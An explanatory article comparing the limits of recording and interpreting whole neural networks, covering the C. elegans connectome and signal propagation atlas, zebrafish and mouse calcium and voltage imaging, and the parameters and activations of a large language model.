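# Recording and Interpreting Whole Neural Networks: Limits in Brains and in Artificial Systems

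## What there is to observe in a neural network

A neural network is a large set of simple, connected units, in which each unit's activity depends on the activity of the units that feed into it. The original neural networks are nervous systems. Artificial neural networks are computer programs that borrow the name and part of the design, and they now include the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. People who want to know how either kind works are drawn to the same plan of recording everything and then working out the answer from the record.

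A full record of a neural network would include the activity of every unit, the strength of every connection and the changes in both, all from the same system over the same period. Nobody has made such a record for any brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) surveyed efforts to copy brains in software for the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and found no animal in which anyone had recorded even 90% of the neurons individually and at the same time. With a language model, anyone who has the files can read every number in the model exactly, but nobody can explain most of what those numbers compute.

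### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. Its branches, the dendrites, collect input, and a longer fibre, the axon, carries output to other cells. Inputs raise or lower the voltage across the cell's membrane. When that voltage passes a threshold, most neurons fire a *spike*, a brief electrical pulse that runs down the axon. A spike lasts about two milliseconds, according to *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013), an analysis of the physical limits on recording brains. One neuron's spikes all look much alike, so the signal is in their timing and frequency. Some neurons fire 500 times a second or faster. Others, perhaps 90% of certain types in certain regions, may go ten seconds or more without firing, so a short recording that includes such a cell could reveal almost nothing about it.

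The roundworm *C. elegans*, the smallest animal that neuroscientists commonly study, is one exception to the spiking rule. Only a few of its neurons seem to spike. Its motor neurons, for example, probably signal with graded voltages, which rise and fall smoothly.

One neuron influences another through a junction called a *synapse*. At a chemical synapse, an arriving spike releases a transmitter that opens channels in the receiving cell, slightly raising its voltage if the synapse is excitatory and lowering it if the synapse is inhibitory. The size of this change is the strength, or *weight*, of the synapse. The weight depends on how much transmitter the sender releases, how many receptors the receiver has, and the synapse's activity a moment before, and it is not stored in the tissue as a single number. Some pairs of neurons also have gap junctions, pores through which current flows directly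 from cell to cell. All of these connections can strengthen, weaken, appear or vanish through use, learning or spontaneous turnover. Such change is called *plasticity*.

### Units, weights and attention

An artificial unit is much simpler. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, here a stored number, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

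The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant offset. A common choice of f keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The result, a, is an *activation*, a number that the network computes for one particular input. With inputs of 1 and 2, weights of 0.5 and −0.1, and no offset, the activation is 0.3. If the second weight is −0.4 instead, the sum is −0.3, so the activation is 0. The weights and offsets together are the network's *parameters*.

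A language model stacks such units in layers. Text enters as *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and the model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer computes on these lists and adds its results to them. The feedforward part of a layer consists of units like the one above and handles each token separately. The other part, *attention*, moves information between tokens. For each token, it scores that token and the ones before it, then mixes in information from them in proportion to the scores. A layer does this many times in parallel, in separate "heads" with their own weights. The scores depend on the text, so attention behaves rather like a connection whose strength changes with every input, although the weights that produce the scores stay fixed. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the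 text and runs the model again.

The weights are set by training. In one *training step*, the model makes predictions on a large batch of text, and the training program calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, then moves them all slightly. When training ends, the weights normally stop changing.

The example model used here has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers, a width of 8,192 (the length of each token's list of numbers) and 64 attention heads per layer, about the same shape as several published models. It stores every number in two bytes, so its weights fill 140 gigabytes. For each token, the lists that pass from layer to layer contain 8,192 × 80 = 655,360 numbers, or 1.3 megabytes. If each layer has 28,672 feedforward units, a usual figure at this size, they add about 2.3 million more numbers per token.

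### Where the analogy breaks down

A weight loosely resembles a synapse, and a unit resembles a neuron even less. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on how much biology they include. Typical artificial networks fall at the bottom of the scales for cell types and time because they have one type of unit and do not model time, only the order of operations. Neurons come in many types and run continuously. They also exchange signals that bypass synapses. The genome of *C. elegans* encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that act over seconds to hours, and a map of synapses does not show the routes they take between cells.

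A language model applies the same weights to every token, so a single unit has one activation for each token in the text. Its activity is therefore defined only for a given token in a given text. A neuron, by contrast, has a single history of activity and cannot return to an earlier point in it.

That last fact gives people who study artificial networks a large practical advantage. They can stop the model, copy it, run it twice on identical input, change one number and run it again. Neuroscientists never get the same brain in the same state twice, and the standard way to map its synapses involves cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick.

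### Sizes

| Network | Neurons or units | Synapses or parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 or 302 | about 7,600 connections |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | about 30 million |
| Fruit fly, adult brain | about 139,000 | about 50 million |
| Mouse | 63 to 75 million | perhaps 400 billion (extrapolated) |
| Human | 61 to 99 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion |
| Example model | 655,360 values between layers and about 2.3 million feedforward units, per token | 70 billion |

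Some of these figures are counts, and others are closer to guesses. The worm is the best known. A history of such maps in Gizmodo gives the traditional 302 neurons, while Zanichelli and colleagues give 300 for the hermaphrodite, the sex that most studies use. The worm's 7,600 connections are roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between nerve and muscle, and 600 gap junctions. The fly figures come from a reconstruction of one female's brain, in which *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* lists 139,255 neurons. In a male, the brain and nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, together have about 166,000.

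The usual figure of 100,000 neurons for the zebrafish refers to the larva's brain. The Fish1 dataset, a whole-brain map released by Harvard and Google, contains 187,053 cell bodies, but that count includes the spinal cord and ganglia (clusters of nerve cells outside the brain), so the two figures do not conflict. The synapse figure comes from the same fish and covers its brain and the front of its spinal cord.

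A mouse brain may have some 400 billion synapses. Nobody has counted them, but Marblestone and colleagues put the density in the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, at close to a billion per cubic millimetre, and the brain's volume at about 420 cubic millimetres. Multiplying the two assumes that synapses are as dense in the rest of the brain as in the cortex, which is doubtful.

The familiar count of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. A later study used the same method on five elderly women's brains and found an average of 67 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. Differences in age and brain weight might account for part of the gap, but Goriely found no clear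 explanation. The firmest synapse estimate that Zanichelli and colleagues cite is 164 trillion, give or take 17%, and it covers only the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex.

Across these animals, the number of connections grows faster than the number of neurons, from about 25 connections per neuron in the worm to 360 in the fly and around 10,000 in the human cortex. The example model's 70 billion parameters should be compared with synapses, if with anything in the brain, rather than with the human brain's 86 billion neurons. The model has 1,400 times as many parameters as the fly's brain has synapses, and somewhat fewer than the mouse's brain has. The human brain has between 1,400 and 14,000 times as many synapses as the model has parameters.

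### Timescales

| Event | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| Spike | about 2 milliseconds |
| Calcium signal after a spike | a few tenths of a second to a second or more |
| Lasting change in a synapse | minutes to days |
| One generated token, example model | roughly 5 to 50 milliseconds |
| One training step, example model | a few seconds |

The table includes the calcium signal because neuroscientists have learned much of what they know about large populations of neurons from *calcium imaging*. They give neurons a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the cell spikes, and film the glow. The glow fades far more slowly than the spike, so a burst of ten spikes in a fifth of a second tends to show up as one long glow. Synapses also undergo changes that last a second or less, in addition to the slower ones in the table.

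The figures for the model are estimates for ordinary hardware. To produce a token, the hardware has to read all 140 gigabytes of weights. Eight accelerator chips with a combined read speed of 27 terabytes a second need about 5 milliseconds for this, plus time for communication between chips and other overheads. Training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token as a rule of thumb, so a batch of 4 million tokens takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. A cluster of 2,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, finishes the batch in about two seconds.

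### Observing and interpreting

There are four things to observe in any of these networks. *Activity* is what the units are doing at a given moment, measured as spikes or voltages in a brain and as activations in a model. *Wiring* is which units connect to which. Researchers usually make a map of a brain's wiring, called a *connectome*, from preserved tissue. *Weights* are the strengths of those connections. *Change in the weights* happens over minutes and days in a brain and over training steps in a model. Observing one of these does not provide the other three, although the phrase "mapping the brain" can suggest that it does.

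For example, suppose a unit has two inputs that are always equal. Its output then depends only on the sum of the two weights, so weights of 1 and 3 produce exactly the same activity as 2 and 2, or 7 and −3. Even an observer who knows exactly how the network is wired could never learn from recordings alone which pair is right, but could find out by silencing one input. This is an example of *perturbation*, which means switching a unit on or off, or altering it, to see what it causes. Real networks have many inputs that vary together, so Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings often fail to determine the parameters of a brain model.

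An interpretation of a network is an account of what the network computes, and it must predict how the network will behave on new inputs and under perturbation. For example, the claim that a certain unit in a language model detects French implies that the unit will be active on French text nobody has tried yet, and perhaps that switching it off will damage the model's French more than its German. If the unit responds to accented letters in any language, the claim is wrong, however well it fit the original examples.

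A copy of a network, however good, is not an interpretation of it. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a *simulation*, which matches a system's outputs, from an *emulation*, which matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. An emulation would be very useful, since anyone could perturb it freely. But copying the 140 gigabytes of the example model takes minutes and yields a perfect emulation of it, and the person who made the copy understands the model no better than before.

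Some neuroscientists hold that understanding a brain requires at least a complete wiring diagram. The review *Connectomes* argues that nobody could make real progress in reverse-engineering a microprocessor without its wiring diagram, though it grants that analogies between brains and electronic circuits are imperfect and often controversial. If correct, the argument shows that the diagram is necessary, but leaves open whether it would be enough, even combined with everything else on the list.

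For a given network, which of activity, wiring, weights and change in the weights can anyone observe completely, at once and in real time, and would someone who observed them all be able to say what the network computes? "Completely" means every unit or connection rather than a sample. "At once" means in the same individual over the same period, which is difficult when mapping the wiring requires a dead brain and recording the activity requires a living one. "In real time" means fast enough to catch the events themselves. For spikes, Marblestone and colleagues set the standard at 1,000 samples per neuron per second, or at least 75 billion bits a second for a mouse.

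People who doubt the plan of recording everything tend to argue both that it cannot be done and that it would not help. These claims need separate evidence. When researchers fail to explain a brain they have only partly recorded, the failure does not favor either claim, because missing data and missing theory could each account for it. Researchers need a network with no missing data to distinguish between these explanations.

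## The roundworm C. elegans: what a complete wiring diagram predicts

*C. elegans* comes closer than any other animal to being a network with no missing data. The worm is about a millimetre long, and its 302 neurons sit in much the same places in every worm, so biologists have been able to name each one. They have also had a map of its wiring since 1986. If such a map were enough to work out how signals travel through a nervous system, we would expect it to have worked first in *C. elegans*.

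### What the 1986 map left out

White and colleagues took 15 years to make the map. They photographed thin slices of worm under an electron microscope and traced each neuron from print to print with coloured pens, because their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, could not handle the task. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the slices came from three adult hermaphrodites, one larva and one adult male. The map had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. Some later researchers filled it by assuming that the neurons already traced were typical of the rest, until *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (Varshney et al., 2011) provided a nearly complete diagram. About ten more datasets now exist, each from a separate worm.

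None of these maps contains the weights. An electron microscope shows where two neurons meet and how large the contact is, so modellers use the number of synapses, or the number of slices that a synapse spans, as a substitute. The sign of a connection (whether it excites or inhibits) is harder to get. Modellers infer it from genes by checking which transmitter the sending cell makes and which receptors the receiving cell has, but many neurons send both kinds of signal to the same partner. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the neuron AFD, which has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate but excites AIY overall because it also signals with neuropeptides. The maps also lack the speed of each connection, the effects of plasticity, and every signal that travels outside the synapses.

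OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, combined the worm's wiring with a detailed model of its body to simulate the animal. Electrical recordings existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels (the pores that control a neuron's voltage), so the builders borrowed many values from other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but it cannot yet learn or find its way by smell or temperature. The crawling is weak evidence that the borrowed values are right, because many different neuron settings can produce the same behaviour.

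### Stimulating neurons instead of watching them

Researchers recorded living worms to fill the gaps, but the first results were discouraging. In 2021 Yemini and colleagues published a colour code for identifying the worm's neurons in recordings. When they compared the recordings with the connectome, they found no correlation between the two. An independent team got the same result a year later (Barker, 2025, *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*). A direct synapse between two neurons was a poor guide to whether they would be active together. However, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) cites imaging work that did link the worm's brain-wide correlations to its hub neurons, which have unusually many connections, and to other features of the wider network.

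Correlations are also a poor guide to causes. If neurons A and B tend to be active together, A may drive B, B may drive A, or a third neuron may drive both. A neuron that stays quiet during the recording provides no correlations. If an experimenter switches A on at random moments and B responds each time, the experimenter knows that the signal went from A to B, though not by which route. Neuroscientists increasingly use the term "causal connectivity" for what such experiments measure, according to the Simons Foundation (2022).

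*The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) builds a research programme on this argument. It treats each neuron as an input-output function, a rule that gives the neuron's activity from the recent activity of the cells feeding into it. If researchers knew this function for every neuron and muscle cell, they could join the functions together in a simulation, attach a simulated body and check whether the simulated worm behaved like a real one under many conditions. To find the functions, they would have to perturb each input, alone and in combination with others, while observing all the outputs.

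### The signal propagation atlas

Randi and colleagues carried out part of such a programme in the worm's head, activating neurons one at a time. They engineered a strain called TWISP ("transgenic worm for interrogating signal propagation"), in which every neuron contained a calcium indicator, the coloured labels and a protein that activates the cell under purple light. The light that makes an indicator glow can easily set off the activating protein too, so they filmed with dim light of a longer wavelength and activated neurons with a separate laser, focused to a spot about the size of one neuron.

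Each worm lay immobilised but awake under the microscope, which imaged the whole head twice a second. Every 30 seconds a computer picked a neuron, usually at random, and a laser stimulated it for a fraction of a second. A session lasted at most 40 minutes, long enough for 80 stimulations. This was too few to cover the 188 neurons in the head, so the team combined results from 113 worms to build the atlas. Together these covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head, counting A to B and B to A separately. The number of observations per pair ranged from 1 to 59.

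To decide whether A affected B, the team compared B's calcium signal after each stimulation of A with B's signal in recordings without any stimulation. They set the threshold so that about 5% of the connections they reported would be false. By this test, 1,310 pairs, or 6%, were functionally connected. A second test identified pairs in which B reliably did not respond. Many pairs passed neither test, so their status is unknown and the 6% is a lower bound. About 11% of the connections were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate, because inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active.

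A functional connection in this sense is the total effect of neuron A on neuron B over all routes. It does not require a direct synapse, and the shortest path through the wiring between functionally connected neurons averaged 2.1 steps.

The atlas broadly agrees with the connectome. Neurons with a direct synapse between them were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons several steps apart. But a large fraction of the directly wired pairs were functionally non-connected, meaning they showed no detectable response in the living worm.

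The number of synapses between A and B describes only the direct route, so for a fairer test the team needed a prediction that included all the others. They built a simulation with weights based on synapse counts, signs inferred from genes and standard assumptions about timing. Then they stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the responses with the real ones. Pairs with large predicted responses did tend to have larger measured ones, but the sizes matched badly. The team scored the match as

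R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

On this scale a perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average response for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, even after the team rescaled its output for the best fit.

Faulty assumptions in the simulation could account for some of this, as Randi and colleagues acknowledge. They also fitted the weights and signs to the measured responses, allowing only connections present in the connectome. The match improved but was still poor. The synapses with no detectable effect are a discrepancy that does not depend on any simulation.

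The atlas did better at predicting what worms do when left alone. For each functionally connected pair, the team fitted a *kernel*, a function k that converts A's past activity into B's response:

response of B at time t = ∫ k(s) × (activity of A at time t − s) ds

The value k(s) is how much A's activity s seconds ago contributes to B now. The team used the kernels to simulate activity in the head and predict which neurons would be active together. They checked these predictions against recordings of unstimulated worms from a different strain. Raw synapse counts predicted the correlations poorly, the simulation based on anatomy did somewhat better, and the kernels did best. The kernels' score rose markedly when the team drove the simulation from six neurons instead of all of them. The team chose those six because they gave the best match, so some of that improvement comes from the selection.

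The TWISP worms crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, and signals may travel differently in them. The team also stimulated only one neuron at a time, so the atlas does not cover what happens when two inputs arrive together.

### Signals outside the synapses

Some strong responses in the atlas had no plausible route through the wiring. Neurons can release neuropeptides and certain other transmitters from packages called dense-core vesicles. These molecules drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with a matching receptor. To test the effect of this signaling, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lacked UNC-31, a protein involved in releasing the vesicles' contents. The mutants had a smaller proportion of functional connections than the other worms, and their responses agreed better with the predictions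 from anatomy. This is the expected result if signals outside the synapses cause part of the mismatch. The agreement was still poor, which suggests that these signals do not cause all of it.

The clearest case is the neuron RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. In ordinary worms, stimulating RID produced strong responses in three neuron types, URX, ADL and AWB, that should not have responded according to the anatomy. In the mutants, these responses shrank or vanished. The shortest wired routes from RID to the three types take two or three steps and rely on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms. All three types carry receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes.

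The team then searched the whole atlas and found 53 pairs that were functionally connected in ordinary worms and reliably unconnected in the mutants. This is probably an undercount, since a pair that communicates both through synapses and outside them would not qualify. The mutation also blocks monoamines, a class of transmitter that includes dopamine and serotonin, so the loss of a connection in the mutants does not by itself prove that neuropeptides were responsible. But for most of the 53 pairs, gene-expression data show a neuropeptide in the first neuron and a matching receptor in the second.

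These signals spread within one second of stimulation, about as quickly as those at synapses, according to The Transmitter's report on the atlas. A model of the worm therefore cannot treat neuropeptides only as a slow background influence.

Other researchers have begun to map this second network using gene expression and laboratory tests of which peptides activate which receptors. They have found 461 activating peptide-receptor pairs so far. On average, each neuron has more neuropeptide connections than synaptic ones, according to Barker. William Schafer, who studies the worm at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, told Drug Target Review that the neuropeptide network is much less centralised than the wired one, which has a few hubs. Like the connectome, this map shows possible routes, and experimenters still have to find out which carry a signal at a given moment.

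### Fitting the weights to the recordings

The strongest defence of the wiring diagram came from the same laboratory as the atlas. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, did not try to read the weights off the anatomy. They used the connectome only to decide which weights could differ from zero, and fitted the values to the atlas recordings. In its simplest form, a model of this type is

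x(t + 1) = W x(t) + u(t) + noise

where x is the list of all the neurons' activities, u is the stimulation and W is the table of weights. Suppose that A connects to B with a weight of 0.5, B connects to C with a weight of 0.4, and A has no synapse onto C. Stimulating A with a strength of 1 gives B an activity of 0.5 one step later and C an activity of 0.2 the step after that. The model thus predicts a response in C that nobody would expect from looking for a synapse between A and C.

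Creamer and colleagues tested the model on worms left out of the fitting. It predicted the responses of individual neurons 92% as well as the reproducibility of those responses allowed. It could also predict the activity of withheld neurons from the activity of the others. Models with the same number of connections in shuffled positions did much worse, and adding connections absent from the connectome brought no improvement. The result for shuffled wiring is the most persuasive, because any model with enough adjustable weights might fit the data, but the fitted weights predicted well only with the worm's real wiring.

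Responses vary a good deal from worm to worm and from trial to trial, which limits how well any model can predict them. The 92% is the model's score as a share of that limit, so the model may still leave much of what happens in a particular worm unexplained. Randi and colleagues scored their simulation directly against the measured responses, so the two figures are not comparable.

The model's success does not settle what role neuropeptides play. If a peptide carries a signal from A to C, the fitting procedure can often imitate it by adjusting weights along some wired path between them. Creamer told Barker that signalling outside the synapses may be very important for any individual connection even if it accounts for little of the total. He also thought that variation between worms could hide some of its effect. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved, welcomed the evidence that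 wiring shapes activity, but remarked that researchers cannot tell from the model where the causality comes from. He suggested testing it on a part of the nervous system that is already fairly well understood, such as the sensory pathways. The fitted W, a table of several thousand numbers, can predict a response without explaining what the circuit is for.

The worm's anatomy and signalling also differ in overall organisation. *Diverging Network Architecture of the C. elegans Connectome and Signaling Network* (Dvali and colleagues, 2025) compared the groups of neurons that are densely wired together with the groups that respond alike to stimulation. The groups did not match outside the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. The best-connected neurons in the two networks also differed, except for one pair, AVEL and AVER, which help the worm move backward. These differences are compatible with the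 fitted model, because the same wiring can carry very different patterns of signals depending on the weights, which anatomy does not reveal. For the fruit fly, whose wiring is also known, *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) also proposes combining the connectome with perturbation data.

### Half of the neurons at a time

All of this evidence comes from incomplete recordings. The best coverage so far is roughly half of the worm's neurons at once, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. In one of the largest datasets, Atanas and colleagues filmed about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each, at 1.7 frames a second. They followed about 150 neurons in the head, which is almost every neuron there, according to Scientific American. "Whole-brain" recordings like this one leave out the motor neurons along the body.

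Theory may help fill in the rest. Beiran, in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, found that with the connectome, recordings from a small number of neurons are enough to infer the activity of unrecorded ones well above chance. The number of recorded neurons required depends on the network's *dimensionality*, the number of independent patterns needed to describe its joint activity, and not on how many neurons it has. Without the connectome, the inference fails. Wiring and recordings are therefore far more useful together than separately, provided that the wiring diagram fits the recorded animal.

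Researchers usually combine the anatomy of a few worms with the activity of many others, assuming that a neuron with a given name does the same job in each. Haspel and colleagues consider this reasonable because the identity and function of neurons are largely the same across individuals. The atlas partly supports them, since kernels for the same pair of neurons resembled one another more than they resembled kernels for other pairs. But kernels for the same pair also varied, and for some pairs even the sign of the response changed between trials or worms. Some synapses also differ between genetically identical worms.

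Averaging across worms can also produce a network that no animal has. Suppose a behaviour requires two weights whose product is 1. One worm might have weights of 2 and 0.5, and another 0.5 and 2. Both behave normally, but averaging them gives two weights of 1.25, whose product is about 1.56, so the averaged network would not produce the behaviour. Nobody knows how often weights in real worms compensate for each other like this, and Haspel and colleagues list it among the open questions.

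*Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* (2025) argues that because worms can learn within about a minute, an average over trials may describe a circuit's general role but miss changes from one minute to the next. Its model lets one neuron's influence on another vary over time. A companion article, *Dynamical systems show the flexibility of neural connectivity*, describes shifts in the connectivity between interneurons (neurons that link other neurons) without any obvious change in their activity. A single fixed table of weights would not capture these shifts.

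Boyden and Körding, who both signed the earlier proposal, now call for all the measurements to come from the same worm (*Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, 2025). This would remove the need to assume that different worms are alike, but it would severely limit the number of experiments. The head's 188 neurons form 17,578 pairs that could be stimulated together. At one stimulation every 30 seconds, trying each pair once would take about 146 hours, and trying every group of three would take more than a year. A worm lives for about two weeks and tolerates a few hours of imaging, enough for several hundred stimulations.

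## Imaging most of a fish brain and a million mouse neurons

The largest recordings of the worm follow about 150 neurons at a time. Neuroscientists have used the same basic method, calcium imaging, to record more than 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and about a million in a mouse. With recordings this large, they can test whether recording more neurons improves predictions of what a brain will do next, and whether the activity of a large population is simpler than the number of neurons suggests.

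### What light allows

Photons from a glowing neuron reach the microscope at random, so a count of N photons has a relative error of about 1/√N. With 10,000 photons per neuron per frame, the error is 1%. A camera running a hundred times faster would collect only 100, raising the error to 10%, enough to hide a faint flicker. Brighter light restores the count but shortens the recording, because it also bleaches the indicator (destroys the molecules that glow), as *Voltage imaging in zebrafish using high-speed light-sheet microscopy* (Böhm, Wang and Kawashima, 2026) explains.

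Imaging deep tissue is a separate problem, because brain tissue scatters light much as milk does. To see into a mouse's brain, most laboratories use two-photon microscopy, in which an infrared laser makes the indicator glow only where the beam comes to a focus. Any glow that reaches the detector must have come from that point, even if it scattered on the way out. But the laser has to scan the points one at a time, waiting a few nanoseconds at each for the indicator to stop glowing, and too much laser power damages the tissue with heat.

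A light-sheet microscope is much faster, because it lights a whole plane from the side while a camera photographs the plane from above. This only works in tissue that is transparent from more than one direction, such as that of the larval zebrafish, whose brain is only about a millimetre long and 0.3 millimetres deep. A light-field microscope captures an entire volume in one exposure. *Snapshot 3D at the speed frontier*, a 2026 review of the technique, describes versions that work even in the mouse cortex, which scatters light, though they record thousands of neurons rather than hundreds of thousands.

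In *Blazed oblique plane microscopy reveals scale-invariant inference of brain-wide population activity*, Hoffmann, Henninger and colleagues (2023) used a light sheet to image the brain of adult *Danionella cerebrum*, a fish with the smallest known brain of any adult vertebrate and no bone over the top of it. They sent a tilted sheet of light through the same lens that collects the glow, so they needed only one opening. They recorded up to 41,000 active neurons once a second, from regions across the brain. That is about 6% of the fish's estimated 650,000 neurons, so "brain-wide" here describes how widely the recorded cells were spread.

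### Calcium imaging and voltage imaging

Because the calcium signal is slow, a microscope that returns to each neuron only once or twice a second can still catch some of the glow after a spike. But the slow signal also means that the recording does not show which of two neurons fired first if they fired within the same few tenths of a second.

*Voltage imaging* uses indicators whose brightness follows the voltage across the cell membrane, so it can show individual spikes and smaller voltage changes that do not lead to a spike. Böhm and colleagues describe why it is much harder. The microscope has to return to each neuron hundreds of times a second, which leaves few photons per frame. The indicator sits only in the membrane, and a zebrafish neuron is just 5 micrometres wide, so it appears two to four times dimmer than a large neuron in the mammalian cortex. Neighbouring neurons also lie so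 close together that their membranes blur into each other. Experimenters often reduce this blurring by putting the indicator in only some of the neurons, but then the recording cannot cover every neuron.

An early experiment recorded about a dozen midbrain neurons in swimming larvae. Some fell silent during swimming, some fired for 20 to 30 milliseconds around its start, and others fired in time with the swimming but slightly after the signal in the spinal cord. Calcium imaging would have had trouble separating the last two groups.

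Zeguan Wang, who co-wrote the review, and collaborators made the largest voltage recording so far. They built a microscope with two cameras that together take about 6,000 pictures a second, and used it to scan 30 planes through the larval fish's brain 200 times a second. They recorded more than 25,000 neurons, roughly a quarter of the total. When the fish saw a light, a group of neurons fired in a sequence that repeated from trial to trial with millisecond precision. A calcium recording at one volume a second would have shown these neurons lighting up together.

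Even this microscope falls short of the 1,000 samples a second that Marblestone and colleagues set as the standard for recording spikes. Each plane is exposed for at most a sixth of a millisecond in every five milliseconds, so a spike could begin and end between exposures unless the indicator's response outlasts it. Böhm and colleagues say that recording spikes from an entire brain is within reach. This is a forecast, but a reasonable one for an animal this small and transparent.

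### Forecasting the activity of a fish's brain

If a recording of most of a brain contains what determines the brain's next state, a good enough model should be able to predict later activity in the recording from earlier activity. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a public test, the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark.

Researchers held the head of a six-day-old larva in place under a light-sheet microscope and left its tail free. A projector showed moving patterns beneath the fish, and electrodes picked up the swimming signals in its tail so that a computer could move the patterns as if the fish were really swimming. Over two hours the fish went through nine conditions, including drifting stripes, flashes and darkness. The microscope took 7,879 volumes, one every 914 milliseconds. The brain changed shape slightly during the session, so the team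 had to realign every volume before they could follow individual cells. They then outlined about 2,000 neurons by hand and trained a program to find the rest. It found 71,721 probable neurons, about 70% of the usual estimate for the larva's brain.

A forecasting model receives either 4 or 256 consecutive volumes, which is about four seconds or four minutes of activity, and has to predict the next 32 volumes, about half a minute. The score for a prediction h steps ahead is the mean absolute error:

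MAE(h) = average of |predicted activity − recorded activity| over all neurons and all starting times

The models were trained on the first 70% of eight conditions, with the last 20% kept for the final test. Training excluded the ninth condition entirely. For comparison, Lueckmann and colleagues added two baselines that involve no learning. One repeats each neuron's recent average activity, and the other repeats its average response to the current stimulus.

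Most models beat both baselines. With four seconds of context, the best was a U-Net, a network that works directly on the three-dimensional video instead of on a list of each neuron's activity. Its lead was largest when predicting the next volume. With four minutes of context, the U-Net and three of the four other trained models performed about equally well, and a simple linear model did worse.

How far ahead the forecasts hold depends on how much context the model receives and whether the condition is familiar. With four seconds of context, only 53 of 120 runs predicted activity half a minute ahead better than replaying the average response to the stimulus, so much of the apparent skill at that distance could come from the experiment's repetitive schedule. Four minutes of context removed this weakness. In the unfamiliar condition, the U-Net outperformed the other models for only one step,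 less than a second.

A model called Time-Mix predicts each neuron's activity from that neuron's own past and ignores the other 71,720. Given four minutes of context, it did about as well as models that could combine information across the brain. This is the most awkward result for the plan of recording everything. Lueckmann and colleagues suspect that the other models don't use the information from other neurons well. The slow recording speed may also contribute. A signal can cross many synapses in the 914 milliseconds it takes to record one volume, so most of the influence of one neuron on another would occur within a single volume, and the data available to any forecasting model would not show its order.

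Even a perfect model would make forecasting errors, because synapses release transmitter partly at random, the recording does not show the action of neuromodulators, and the experimenters did not control what the fish smelled or felt. Lueckmann and colleagues cannot say how large those errors would be, so it is unknown how much forecasts could improve. Creamer and colleagues could estimate the smallest possible error for the worm because they had repeated responses to the same stimulation.

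This fish may still provide a better test. After the recording, the team preserved its brain and imaged it with an electron microscope at a resolution fine enough to show synapses. Specialists are correcting the automatic tracing by hand. When they finish, the fish will be the first vertebrate with both an activity recording and a wiring diagram of its whole brain. Modellers will then be able to check whether the wiring improves the forecasts.

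### A million neurons in the mouse

In *High-speed, cortex-wide volumetric recording of neuroactivity at cellular resolution*, Demas, Manley and colleagues (2021) developed light beads microscopy to record many more neurons in an opaque brain. The method splits each laser pulse into 30 copies, delays each copy by a slightly different amount and focuses the copies at different depths. Each pulse therefore lights a column of 30 points in quick succession, and the time at which light reaches the detector shows which point it came from. The microscope measures about 141 million points a second, or one every seven nanoseconds. It could not go much faster, because the glow from one point would overlap with the glow from the next.

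Once the microscope is scanning at its top speed, it can image a larger volume only by imaging it less often. Demas and colleagues recorded more than 200,000 neurons about five times a second in a block of cortex measuring 3 by 5 by 0.5 millimetres, and about a million neurons twice a second in a block measuring 5.4 by 6 by 0.5 millimetres. In both cases, the microscope covered 30 to 40 cubic millimetres of tissue per second. An earlier design by Weisenburger and colleagues, described in *Population imaging of internal state circuits relevant to psychiatric disease* (2025), imaged 1.2 cubic millimetres 17 times a second, or about 21 cubic millimetres per second.

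The million neurons are about 1.5% of the neurons in the mouse's brain, and all of them lie in the top half-millimetre of the cortex. Physical limits constrain how much deeper the imaging can go and how much more light it can use, and these limits apply to any recording of a whole mouse brain.

| Recording | Signal | Neurons | Share of all neurons | Volumes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, moving freely | calcium | about 150 | half | 1.7 |
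| Zebrafish larva, ZAPBench | calcium | 71,721 | about 70% | 1.1 |
| Zebrafish larva | voltage | more than 25,000 | about 25% | 200 |
| Adult *Danionella* | calcium | up to 41,000 | about 6% | 1 |
| Mouse, light beads | calcium | about 1 million | about 1.5% | 2 |

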